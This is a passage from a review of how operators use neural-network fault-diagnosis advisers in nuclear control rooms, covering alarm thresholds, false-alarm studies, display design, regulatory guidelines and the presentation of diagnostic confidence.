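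Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who steered a drifting cursor with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had aids that were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One of these aids caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

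With the false-alarm aid, people took 1.69 seconds to report a failure after a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge before responding. The check was unreliable, because they also accepted 35% of the false alarms. People with the miss-prone aid reacted to its few alarms in 0.37 seconds. They evidently kept watching the gauge while the aid was silent, since they caught 95% of the failures it missed.

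The false-alarm aid also reduced reliance on silence, contrary to the simple prediction. It never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. Yet they steered worse than people with no aid, even before any alarm in the trial. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) supports this with eye tracking, which showed that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention from their other tasks towards the raw data.

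One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made the two equally visible. Sixty students searched blurred images for a target after seeing a red cue (target present) or a green one (no target), and learned after each image whether they had been right. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, people made no use of the green ones, although 90% of those were correct. More errors in the green cues did not affect how people treated the red ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear missing something, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting an all-clear.

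Experiments with a simulated chemical control room, which Schuler reviews, also show that reliance on silence is easily weakened. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that blind compliance fell by about 25% when the share of real alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance on silence fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%.

In four later experiments, Manzey and colleagues varied whether people could check an alarm. Many people ignored usually false alarms when they had no way to check them. Being able to check made this far less common, even if checking took more effort, but a heavier workload in the other task led people to ignore alarms again. A control room crew can nearly always check a diagnosis against the instruments. This should make them less likely to ignore diagnoses in quiet periods, but may not during a severe transient.

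Schuler's analysis of 22 studies found that as the share of real alarms rose, people checked alarms less often and more often followed them without checking. The two trends crossed when about 70% of alarms were real. This crossing point is rough, because only three of the studies measured how often people checked alarms.

More false alarms are not always harmful. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while a 75% reliable alert warned of approaching aircraft. Misses and false alarms were equally common in one experiment, while the other had four false alarms for each miss. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better.

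The two studies may disagree because they tested very different thresholds. In the two-level version of the alert, lowering the threshold reduced the share of alerts that were real only from 78% to 72%. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of alarms from the aid prone to false alarms were real, and it sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A moderate excess of false alarms may therefore be worthwhile as long as most alarms are still real. However, faults occurred in about half the events in both studies, which makes it far easier to keep most alarms real than it would be in a plant.

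### Alarm and operator as one system

A designer usually sets an alarm's threshold to get the best balance between the alarm's own hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that this is generally the wrong setting for the alarm and operator together. They treated the two as a single two-stage detection system. When the alarm sounds, the operator examines noisy data that partly overlap with the alarm's and makes the final decision.

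The share of faults that the crew and adviser catch together depends heavily on how the operator divides attention, which depends on the alarm's threshold. Suppose an adviser with a low threshold announces 99% of faults, but its many false alarms force the crew to rush each check. If they confirm only 80% of the real faults it announces, they catch 79% of all faults. With a higher threshold, the adviser announces only 95.5% of faults, but if the crew then have time to confirm 95% of those, they catch 91%. These confirmation rates are invented, and a designer would have to measure them with crews under a realistic workload.

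The overlap between the operator's data and the adviser's also matters, because an operator who checks the faulty gauge that caused the adviser's wrong diagnosis will often make the same mistake.

### The 70% estimate

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They combined 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none, and scored each by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse. They then fitted a straight line of score against reliability, the percentage of events that the aid classified correctly. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

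Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped studies without a proper comparison, added newer ones, and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found that an aid did harm, and without them Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point. Both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks, and one was the published version of the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

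Overall reliability is also a poor measure for a plant adviser. The network in the first example is right in 99.9% of its checks, far above any of these limits, yet 91% of its announcements are false. A screen that never announced anything would be right even more often, in 99.99% of checks.

Rein and colleagues had this problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool's reliability was above the whole interval when they counted all its correct rejections and below it when they counted none. They considered the share of warnings that are real more meaningful to controllers, but found no reliable link in the studies between that share and how much an aid helped.

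The 70% figure should not serve as an acceptance limit for a nuclear adviser. The studies mostly tested simple alarms that report whether a problem exists, whereas a nuclear adviser has to choose one fault out of dozens. Whether an adviser helps also depends on how well the crew diagnose each fault without it.

### A low or a high threshold in the control room

The main argument for a low threshold is that a missed fault can have far worse consequences than an unnecessary check. The chemical control room results add a second argument, since people quickly stop relying on an alarm's silence once it has missed something. A low threshold also lets the adviser speak earlier, and much of the adviser's value is the extra time it gives operators.

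The arguments for a low threshold are weaker in a plant that already has conventional alarms and automatic protection. If the adviser misses a pump trip, the pressure alarm still sounds and the crew diagnose the fault as they would have without the adviser. But false announcements add to the alarms the crew already have to deal with. More than a hundred alarms went off at Three Mile Island, and another would have helped little unless the crew had reason to believe it.

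A designer can avoid some of this conflict by setting a lower threshold after a conventional alarm than before one. Suppose one such alarm in five comes from a fault that the network was trained to recognise. The base rate is then 20% instead of 1 in 10,000, and over 99% of the first example's announcements would be real. That figure is too optimistic, because a failed sensor can trigger the alarm and cause a false diagnosis at the same time. But even if the false alarm rate rose to 5% after an alarm, 83% of the announcements would be real. The crew are also already looking for a cause, so a wrong suggestion disrupts them less than it would if it interrupted other work.

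The adviser's threshold for speaking should be high until an alarm sounds. But a slow leak, which may take a long time to set off a conventional alarm, is one of the faults where early advice is most valuable. The designer can require the diagnosis to persist for several minutes before the adviser announces it. A slow fault leaves time for this delay, which removes brief false alarms but not the persistent ones caused by a drifting sensor. Another option is to use graded alarms, which show how likely a fault is, instead of relying on a single threshold.

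A fairly low threshold is easier to defend for flags on doubtful diagnoses. If 1% of diagnoses were wrong, Shin and Lee's detector would flag only 4% of them all, and each unjustified flag would lead the crew to make a check that they should probably make anyway. But a crew who see a few transients a year might go years without a justified flag. They would have to learn from training that about one flag in five is right, and that a flagged diagnosis is still far more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one.

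## Choosing what the adviser tells the operator

Besides naming a fault, an adviser can list other candidates, report its confidence, point out a suspect sensor, show which readings led to the diagnosis and forecast how the disturbance will develop. An operator has time to read only some of this during a transient. Cho and Lee observe that most research on AI diagnosis in nuclear plants is aimed at a single accurate result, with little attention to how operators would use it. They chose what their own display would show by working out what an operator has to decide and what could go wrong at each step.

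### The decision ladder

Cho and Lee used a model by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how technicians and plant operators find faults. His decision ladder describes the steps between noticing a disturbance and acting on it. After a low-pressure alarm in the component cooling water system, the full sequence might be:

1. The alarm alerts the operator.
2. The operator collects readings. The pressure is low, the surge tank is draining and the pump is drawing its normal current.
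3. From these readings, the operator identifies the state of the plant, which is a leak in the loop.
4. The operator predicts the consequences. The equipment that the loop cools will start to overheat, and the reactor may trip.
5. The operator settles on a goal, such as isolating the leak while the reactor keeps running.
6. The operator selects a procedure that achieves the goal.
7. The operator carries it out.

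The early steps climb one side of the ladder towards the choice of a goal, and the later ones go down the other side towards action. Experienced operators often cut across, going straight from familiar readings to a procedure. This saves time but fails when a different fault produces the same readings. At Three Mile Island, the operators saw a high level in the pressurizer and went straight to a practised response, cutting back the water that the core needed.

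An adviser that only names a fault creates another shortcut, which lets the operator go straight from the alert to the identified state. If the diagnosis is wrong, the operator has skipped the step where they would have found contrary readings. Cho and Lee therefore want the display to support the steps in between, where the operator considers and compares several possible states.

Rasmussen also distinguished two ways of searching for a fault. In a symptomatic search, the operator compares the plant's symptoms with known patterns. The abnormal procedures are written to encourage this kind of search. In a topographic search, the operator works through the plant's systems, ruling out healthy parts until only the failed component is left. An adviser that picks from a fixed list of faults supports only the symptomatic search.

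Choi, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs*, designed a prototype called AIDAA. It normally lists candidate procedures. If none of them fits, the operator can open a list of systems that may be faulty, which shows the confidence in each and the number of alarms it has raised. The operator can then open a diagram with the abnormal part highlighted. Trained models produce both lists, so both could be wrong if the fault is unfamiliar. The alarm counts are safer evidence because they come from fixed setpoints.

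### From possible errors to seven kinds of information

Cho and Lee combined the ladder with ATHEANA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for analysing human error. It divides an operator's work in an abnormal situation into four stages. For each stage, Cho and Lee listed errors an operator might make and information that might prevent them.

| Stage | Possible error | Information that might prevent it |
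|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detection | Missing a critical alarm, or believing a faulty sensor | Alert, sensor checks, procedure entry conditions |
| Situation assessment | Mistaking the cause of the disturbance | Diagnosis and the reasons for it |
| Response planning | Misjudging the time available and acting late | Time left before a trip, forecast of key variables |
| Response implementation | Omitting a step, operating the wrong control or acting late | Help with procedures and actions |

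They left the last stage to a separate part of the support system. For diagnosis, Cho and Lee arrived at seven kinds of information:

- **Alert:** something abnormal has happened.
- **Diagnostic result:** the most likely abnormal state.
- **Diagnostic candidates:** other possible states, with the confidence in each.
- **Diagnostic reasons:** the systems and variables that contributed to the diagnosis, and how much.
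- **Trip margin time:** the predicted time left before the reactor trips.
- **Entry conditions:** whether the plant meets the conditions for entering the procedure that goes with the diagnosis.
- **Signal validation:** whether the sensors behind the symptoms are reliable.

The entry conditions are especially useful because they don't depend on the network. People wrote them into the procedure, and the software only compares readings with setpoints. If the network diagnoses a leak but the tank level is normal, the operator can see the conflict. The conditions are better for exposing a wrong diagnosis than for confirming a right one, because several procedures share symptoms. A faulty sensor can also cause errors in both the network's diagnosis and the entry-condition check, so the display needs separate information about the sensors.

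This way of choosing content has two weaknesses. It does not show how often each error occurs, so it cannot be used to decide which information deserves the most space. The table also covers only errors that crews make without an adviser, but installing one creates new errors, above all accepting a wrong diagnosis. If Cho and Lee had included that error, they might have added an eighth kind of information, a warning that the plant is in an unfamiliar state.

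### The screen in the order an operator would use it

Cho and Lee put the seven kinds of information on one screen, to spare operators from switching between displays. Their slides use the example of a rising water level in the condenser hotwell, where steam from the turbine collects after it has turned back into water. The operator would work through the screen roughly as follows:

1. A button in the plant's normal display lights up, and the operator selects it to open the diagnosis screen. A conventional alarm can trigger it, but so can the trained model if it detects a deviation before any alarm sounds.
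2. A yellow panel gives the number of the abnormal operating procedure and the name of the abnormal state. Clicking on it opens the list of candidates with the confidence in each. If the operator selects another candidate, the rest of the screen changes to match.
3. The next panel shows the time left before a trip, with a colour for its urgency. Clicking on it lists the variables that could cause the trip and how close each is to its limit.
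4. A diagram of the plant marks the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis in red, those that contributed less in orange and those that contributed least in yellow.
5. A table marks each entry condition as true or false. Sensor problems appear here in grey, but only if the software has found one.
6. Clicking on any of these items brings up the variables behind it in a shared panel, with their current values, setpoints and trends.

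A button beside the diagnosis opens the procedure itself.

Cho and Lee's plan for the screen keeps four things always visible: the state of the plant, the alarms, the top diagnosis and the check of its entry conditions. The operator has to ask for the other candidates and their confidence, the trends, the contributions to the diagnosis, the details of the sensor checks and the information about trip margins. The finished design shows a little more by default. The trip time and the coloured diagram have their own panels, and only the variables behind them require a click.

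Cho and Lee expect the layout to reduce mental load and make judgements faster and more accurate, but they have not tested it with operators. They plan to connect it to a simulator and measure operators' awareness of the situation, response time and diagnostic accuracy. Many other support systems for control rooms have not been tested with users either. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined 25 studies from the previous ten years and found that only 11 involved users in the assessment.

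Some choices look doubtful even before a trial. Cho and Lee argue for presenting several candidates instead of one confirmed diagnosis, yet the screen opens with a single diagnosis and shows its confidence only after a click. Diagnoses at 95% and 40% confidence would look the same to an operator who does not click. The sensor warning appears late in the sequence and in an inconspicuous colour, although a failed sensor could invalidate everything above it. If no warning appears, the sensors could be healthy or the check could have stopped working. The procedure button lets a hurried operator go from the diagnosis to the procedure without looking at the entry conditions.

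Moving the confidence and any sensor warning into the yellow panel would address most of this, but it would also make the panel slower to read, which is presumably why Cho and Lee kept it so simple.

### One diagnosis or a ranked list

A single diagnosis is quick to read and leads to one procedure. The main argument for a list is that it at least reminds the operator that other explanations exist. People who have settled on one explanation tend to stop considering others, as the crew did at Three Mile Island. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, then a researcher at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, asked whether a computer that offered its own solution would lead people to consider more possibilities or fewer.

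A list ranked by likelihood still leaves the operator to decide what to do. Woods asks whether the user should act on the most likely entry or also weigh the consequences, and what to do if several entries score highly, none does, or the scores keep changing. He also warns that such scores may be good enough to rank the candidates while the differences between them mean little, but people will still read 80% as twice as likely as 40%.

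Acting on a less likely diagnosis can be better if missing it would do more harm. Suppose the adviser gives a pump trip 65% and a leak 35%, and both figures are calibrated. Treating a leak as a pump trip has a loss of 10, because starting a second pump would push more water out through the hole. Treating a pump trip as a leak has a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 for acting on the pump trip diagnosis and 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 for acting on the leak diagnosis. If checking the surge tank has a loss of 0.1, the operator should check it before acting on either diagnosis.

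These costs are invented, but the example shows that besides names and percentages, the operator needs to know which candidate would be dangerous to overlook and which reading would separate the candidates. Choi and colleagues' AIDAA supplies part of this information. Beside each candidate procedure, it shows the confidence, how many entry conditions the plant meets and whether the procedure contains urgent actions. An operator can then check the second candidate first if it cannot wait.

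Neither Cho and Lee nor Choi and colleagues compared operators who saw a list of diagnoses with operators who saw only one, so the case for a list rests on reasoning about the task. That case is strongest when two faults have similar scores. When one fault scores far higher than the others, a list of five may only give the operator more to read. The designer could then show the leading diagnosis with its confidence and let the operator click to see the rest.

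### Status displays and command displays

An adviser can use a status display, which reports the state of the plant ("leak in the cooling water loop"), or a command display, which tells the operator what to do ("isolate the loop"). A command lets the operator skip the later steps of the ladder, but it hides the diagnosis it is based on.

The best evidence on this choice comes from aviation. Pilots mostly judge icing by looking at the ice's thickness, which is a poor guide to its effect on performance and control. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that would estimate this effect from the aircraft's behaviour, with neural networks among the methods explored. Such a system could be wrong, since in simulations long waves in the atmosphere reduced the aircraft's performance in a way that could resemble icing.

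In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both kinds of display for such a system with 27 pilots in a simulator. Nine had a status display, nine a command display and nine no aid. The pilots flew 20 approaches on which they ran into icing. The experimenters varied whether the aid was right, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

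Status and command displays both helped pilots when the information was accurate, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid. Wrong information did the most harm on command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work, including process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

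A likely explanation is that people can check a status display against what they observe. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot who reads "tail ice" can compare this with how the aircraft is handling before choosing a response, but a pilot who reads "raise the flaps" first has to work out which problem the system has diagnosed. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only nine pilots, and landing an iced aircraft allows less time than most plant disturbances. Still, the study compared the two displays directly and included wrong advice.

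The distinction between a diagnosis and a command is less clear in a nuclear plant, because each diagnosis leads to a written procedure. An adviser that displays a procedure number, as Cho and Lee's does, is close to giving a command. A crew that accepts the wrong number will get the wrong instructions. But the procedure also lists the symptoms to expect, so the crew, unlike a pilot following a command, has another chance to notice the mistake before acting.

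AIDAA gives commands when no procedure fits the situation, which may be the worst time to give them. A trained model proposes actions to restore the faulty system, and the screen highlights them in yellow. A trained model is most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar situations like these, and wrong advice in unfamiliar conditions was especially harmful for the pilots. But a crew also needs help most when it has no procedure. A safer version could show which function the plant has lost and which equipment could restore it, and let the crew choose what to do.

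Commands are easier to justify when the crew has only seconds to act and the problem is narrow enough to test thoroughly, as with the collision-avoidance system in airliners. Identifying which of two hundred faults has occurred is too broad a problem to test that thoroughly, and the crew has more than seconds to act.

### An answer to accept or material to reason with

Woods also objected to the typical expert system of the 1980s, in which the computer selected the data to collect, the user fetched them, and the computer offered a solution that the user could accept or reject. The designers had built the machine expert first and then used the person only to gather data and filter out bad solutions.

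Woods thought the second job was harder than designers assumed. To recognise a wrong solution, the user needs much of the skill that the computer was supposed to supply, and may lose that skill by leaving the work to the computer. The user is also responsible for the outcome but has little real power over it. If users would be severely blamed for wrongly overriding the computer, some may stop overriding it. Others may protect themselves by finding reasons to reject everything it offers. Users can instead solve the problem independently and compare answers, but then the computer saves them no work.

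Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used such a system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system was designed for technicians who would only gather data and answer its questions, but they usually had to do more. The system's instructions were sometimes incomplete, it could not handle some situations, and the technicians had to recover from errors. They needed substantial knowledge and initiative to find the fault, and the design gave them little help with any of this work.

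A neural network in a modern control room receives most of its data directly from the instruments, so the operator no longer has to gather them but still has to do the filtering. Operators also know things that aren't in the instrument data, for example that a technician is testing a valve or that a field operator has found water on the floor. If the adviser can't use this information, the operator has to combine it with the diagnosis unaided. Woods noticed that some designers of medical systems had proposed letting doctors enter facts they considered important, even if the program then ignored them. That might make users more willing to accept the program's answers, but it would not improve the answers.

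Woods wanted computers to give "informative counsel" and help people reach a decision instead of making it for them. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022), Storath, Zhang and colleagues showed professional pilots two mock-ups that illustrate the difference. In both, a passenger had a heart attack and the pilot had to choose another airport. One mock-up showed a table of nearby airports and marked facts that needed attention, such as a storm on the route or an unreliable helicopter service to the hospital. The other ranked the airports by criteria the pilot had set and recommended one.

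The pilots seemed to prefer the marked table. They also rejected having to work out during an emergency how far to trust a system, and wanted it to be trustworthy beforehand. Storath and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They are preferences voiced in discussions of a single scenario, and don't show which version leads to better decisions. The task also differs from diagnosis, because choosing an airport means trading off many criteria, whereas a diagnosis is right or wrong.

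A plant adviser could do the same by reporting that the surge tank is draining while the pump current is normal, without naming a fault. This would keep the operator involved, but it would lose much of the speed that makes an adviser attractive, and a crew might not recognise a fault they had never practised. A reasonable compromise is to present the diagnosis as a hypothesis, with the evidence for and against it. The coloured diagram in Cho and Lee's design shows only what contributed to the diagnosis. The "false" entries in the table of entry conditions are the evidence against it, which is a good reason to make them as prominent as the diagnosis.

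### What the regulator's guidelines ask for

NRC staff review control room designs against the agency's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). The third revision, published in 2020, has a short section (9.7) on computerized operator support systems, which include systems that diagnose faults. The guidelines are not legal requirements, and reviewers can accept a design that departs from them.

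All nine guidelines in the section come from a 1994 report. Several assume that the system reasons with explicit rules, as the expert systems of that time did. The table lists the five that are hardest to apply to a trained network.

| What the guideline asks for | Problem with a trained network |
|---|---|
| Users can understand the system's logic | The logic is spread over thousands of weights |
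| The system provides its rules and knowledge base on request | It has no rules to show |
| The display shows how certain the analysis is, and why | The network's top score may not be calibrated, and gives no reason for the certainty |
| The system alerts the user to a problem beyond its capabilities | The network needs a separate check, which will miss some cases |
| The system lists the rules behind each conclusion afterwards | It can save its inputs and outputs, but not a chain of reasoning |

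The other four are easier to meet. Users should be able to choose among problem-solving strategies if the system has more than one, control how detailed an explanation is, quickly retrieve earlier exchanges and print a record. To help with strategy, for example, the NRC suggests letting users state and test their own hypotheses. Cho and Lee's screen partly does this by letting the operator switch to another candidate. A designer could extend this to faults that the network did not list.

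The NRC's example of a certainty scale, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), is another sign of the section's age. In the expert systems that used such scales, zero meant the evidence favoured neither side, but on a probability scale it means the diagnosis is impossible. If an adviser followed this example, operators used to percentages would need the scale explained.

Newer guidelines elsewhere in the same chapter suit a network better. One is that the display should show how reliable the automation currently is, for instance with green for conditions it was designed for, yellow when conditions start to differ from these and red when operators can no longer rely on the automation. This signal could be based on how far the current inputs are from the training data, although the operators D'Souza consulted did not want a similar traffic light. Another is that operators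 should be warned when conditions fall outside the range in which the automation works reliably, for example when input values are outside set limits. For a network, separate limits on each input are not enough, because every reading can be within its normal range while the combination is new.

The guidelines also recommend short explanations that expand on request. At a minimum, these should answer questions such as what event led to the present state and what its consequences are. An adviser can answer some of these questions from the plant's readings and a forecast, without explaining how the network works. Choi and colleagues also used NUREG-0700 in designing AIDAA. Following its guidance that operators should see the system's reasoning, they added a pop-up window that shows how much each variable contributed to the diagnosis. This is a fair attempt, but "tank level, 40%" only shows how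 much the network relied on one variable. It doesn't state a rule that an operator could dispute, such as "falling pressure and falling tank level suggest a leak".

Section 9.7 does not answer several questions that matter for systems that learn from data. It sets no standard for how closely reported confidence should match the adviser's record of correct diagnoses, or for how many unfamiliar states the adviser may fail to flag. It does not cover retraining, after which a network may fail on cases it used to diagnose correctly, so the crew's knowledge of its weak points may no longer hold. It also gives no preference between a list and a single diagnosis, or between a status display and commands. A designer has to justify those choices to the reviewers with evidence from operators.

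## Showing how sure the network is

An experiment with pilots is the closest test of whether operators benefit from seeing an aid's confidence. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other fifteen saw its continually updated confidence.

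The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, in which the iced wing loses much of its lift. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This matters because wrong advice had left pilots worse off than no advice in Sarter's earlier icing experiment.

### Why an average is not enough

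Suppose a neural network makes 100 diagnoses at a plant and gets 86 right. It reports high confidence in 80, of which 76 are right, and low confidence in the other 20, of which 10 are right. If the crew knows only the 86% average, it has equal reason to believe every diagnosis. If it has time to check 20 thoroughly and picks them at random, it will examine about 3 of the 14 wrong ones. If it also sees the confidence levels, it can check the 20 low-confidence diagnoses instead, which include 10 of the 14 wrong ones.

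Updating the displayed confidence may also help people adjust their trust. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reviews evidence that trust lags well behind changes in a system's reliability, and that people adjust it less and less as they gain experience. A crew used to good diagnoses at full power would probably be slow to become wary if the diagnoses got worse during startup. A drop in the displayed confidence gives them a reason to be wary before they see a mistake.

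The reversals are the most interesting result for a control room, because the crew at Three Mile Island held on to a wrong explanation for over two hours. A pilot can also abandon a correct response too early, but the lower number of stalls suggests that the reversals did more good than harm. A pilot can feel within moments whether a response is working, but a crew that has isolated part of a cooling loop may wait minutes for the temperatures to react, so it would have to rely on the displayed confidence for longer.

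### How people use the number

In Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students saw a simulated radar image for one second and then received advice from an aid that was 75%, 50% or 25% confident that the image contained a target. The aid showed this percentage on a coloured bar of matching length. The percentages were calibrated, so a target was present in that percentage of the images at each level.

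With clear images, participants reported a target in about 77% of trials when the aid's confidence was highest, 52% at the middle level and 34% at the lowest. But they also made more false alarms as confidence rose, reporting a target in 63% of the empty images at the highest level, compared with 26% at the lowest and 36% with no aid. Spain and Bliss regard this as a drawback of showing confidence and compare it to automation bias.

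That reading is probably too harsh. Someone who knows that three out of four images contain a target should need less evidence from the image itself to report one, and will therefore make more false alarms on empty images and miss fewer targets. Judging by the published averages, participants were right on about 70% of the clear images at the highest confidence. They would have been right on 75% if they had answered "target" every time, so if anything they gave the confidence figure too little weight.

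The aid's reputation also changed how people used the same number. Some participants were told the aid was highly advanced, and others that it was obsolete. When images were poor and confidence was 75%, the first group reported a target in 85% of trials and the second in 74%. At 25% confidence, the description made no significant difference. How a vendor describes a network could therefore influence how a crew interprets "75%", even if the crew knows nothing else about the network.

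### When confidence improves the joint decision

People can respond sensibly to a model's confidence without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They made their own prediction, then decided whether to keep it or use a trained model's.

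Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, written as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". This group chose the model's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Participants who did not see the confidence relied on the model about equally in easy and difficult cases. Showing the confidence therefore improved trust calibration, but it did not make the final decisions more accurate.

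Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing the participants' errors with the model's. In the experiment, the participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model was very confident, the participants usually agreed with it already, so they had little to gain from switching to its answer. When it was unsure, the case was hard for the participants too, and their answers were no better than the model's.

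The table compares two crews that might use the adviser that gets 86 of 100 diagnoses right. Each crew can diagnose 70 of the 100 cases correctly without help. Crew A has difficulty with the same cases as the adviser. Crew B is equally good at the cases the adviser finds easy and those it finds difficult, perhaps because it has reports from the field that the network never receives.

| | Right, of 80 with high confidence | Right, of 20 with low confidence | Total right |
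|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Crew A alone | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Crew B alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Crew A, following the adviser only at high confidence | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Crew B, following the adviser only at high confidence | 76 | 14 | 90 |

Crew A does slightly worse than if it had accepted every diagnosis, although it distrusts the network in exactly the right cases. Crew B does better with the network than either would alone. An operator and network together can be more accurate than the network alone only if the operator sometimes has better evidence than the network and can recognise that it is better.

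Zhang and colleagues gave half of their participants a fact that the model lacked, the marital status of the person the prediction was about, and told them they had this advantage. This made no significant difference to how often participants used the model's prediction, or to how much the final decisions improved on the model's own. The extra fact was of little use, since adding it raised the model's accuracy in testing only from 83% to 84%.

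A control room crew can add more than these participants could, because it has reports from the field as well as the instruments that feed the network. When a diagnosis is doubtful, suggesting a check outside the network's inputs is therefore more useful than repeating the largest inputs. The pilots in the icing experiment may have benefited from seeing the aid's confidence partly because they could compare its diagnosis with how the aircraft responded to them.

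### Uncertain diagnoses on a spacecraft

The Daphne experiments are closer to fault diagnosis. Daphne is a virtual assistant for astronauts solving problems on a distant spacecraft without help from mission control. According to Texas A&M Engineering, it combines logic with data-driven methods, so the results are not specific to neural networks.

In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed simulated anomalies with Daphne in two sessions. Daphne described the likelihood of its diagnoses in qualitative terms in one session, and gave numbers and detailed justifications in the other. Each session had a balanced mix of scenarios with high and low diagnostic uncertainty.

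High uncertainty significantly worsened task performance, trust, reliance, satisfaction and participants' confidence in their own answers. The numbers and justifications improved performance most when uncertainty was high, which is when a crew would need them most.

Performance would probably have declined however Daphne presented its uncertain diagnoses, because an uncertain diagnosis leaves more of the problem for the person to solve. Lower trust in an uncertain diagnosis is also appropriate. The decline therefore does not mean that Daphne should have left out the uncertainty. To test whether showing uncertainty helps or harms, a study would have to give people the same uncertain cases with and without the uncertainty displayed.

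The experiment also replaced words with numbers and added justifications at the same time. Either change, or both together, may have produced the improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence for percentages. Justifications can also persuade people of something false. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, one of three styles of explanation led people to rely too much on an AI's advice even when it was wrong.

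Two other Daphne studies measured workload. Josan (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne AT*, reported that average workload fell from 66.0 without the assistant to 45.5 with it. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, divided 30 people among versions of Daphne with high, medium or low accuracy. Accuracy affected people's performance, workload and confidence in their answers, but had no significant effect on trust.

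People may therefore fail to adjust their trust to an assistant's accuracy, but still lose trust when a diagnosis is visibly uncertain. This comparison is tentative, because each participant in the 2025 experiment worked with only one level of accuracy, and an effect could easily go undetected in a group of about ten. Neither workload result shows how much effort it takes just to read and weigh a confidence figure. That effort matters in a transient, when an operator is already handling alarms and procedures.

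### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has more than one level, such as "possible fault" and "likely fault". In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people who did a tracking task while deciding whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. They found that graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. People also used the likelihood levels in their decisions.

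In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey investigated in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* whether graded alarms could reduce the harm that false alarms from single-level systems do when people have several tasks. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that three-stage alarms showed potential in earlier research to reduce this harm and make decisions more accurate.

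Grading can help a crew choose which announcements to check. If an adviser announces 100 faults and 40 are real, a crew with time to check only 30 would find about 12 real faults by choosing at random. If the adviser marks 30 of the faults "likely", of which 27 are real, and the other 70 "possible", of which 13 are real, the crew would find 27 real faults by checking the "likely" ones.

The other 13 are the danger, because operators who learn that "possible" is usually a false alarm may stop responding to it and miss a third of the real faults. Critics of graded alarms have made this objection about aircraft, where a slow response to an unlikely but real warning could be fatal. A designer can reduce the danger by grading announcements by how much harm ignoring them could do, as well as by how likely they are to be right.

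How much grading helps should also depend on the mix of levels and the effort each check takes. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey examined both factors in two studies reported in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. The grades would do little to narrow the crew's work if 95 of the 100 announcements were "possible", and the crew would hardly need grades if it could check every announcement with a glance at the surge tank level.

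### One diagnosis in six formats

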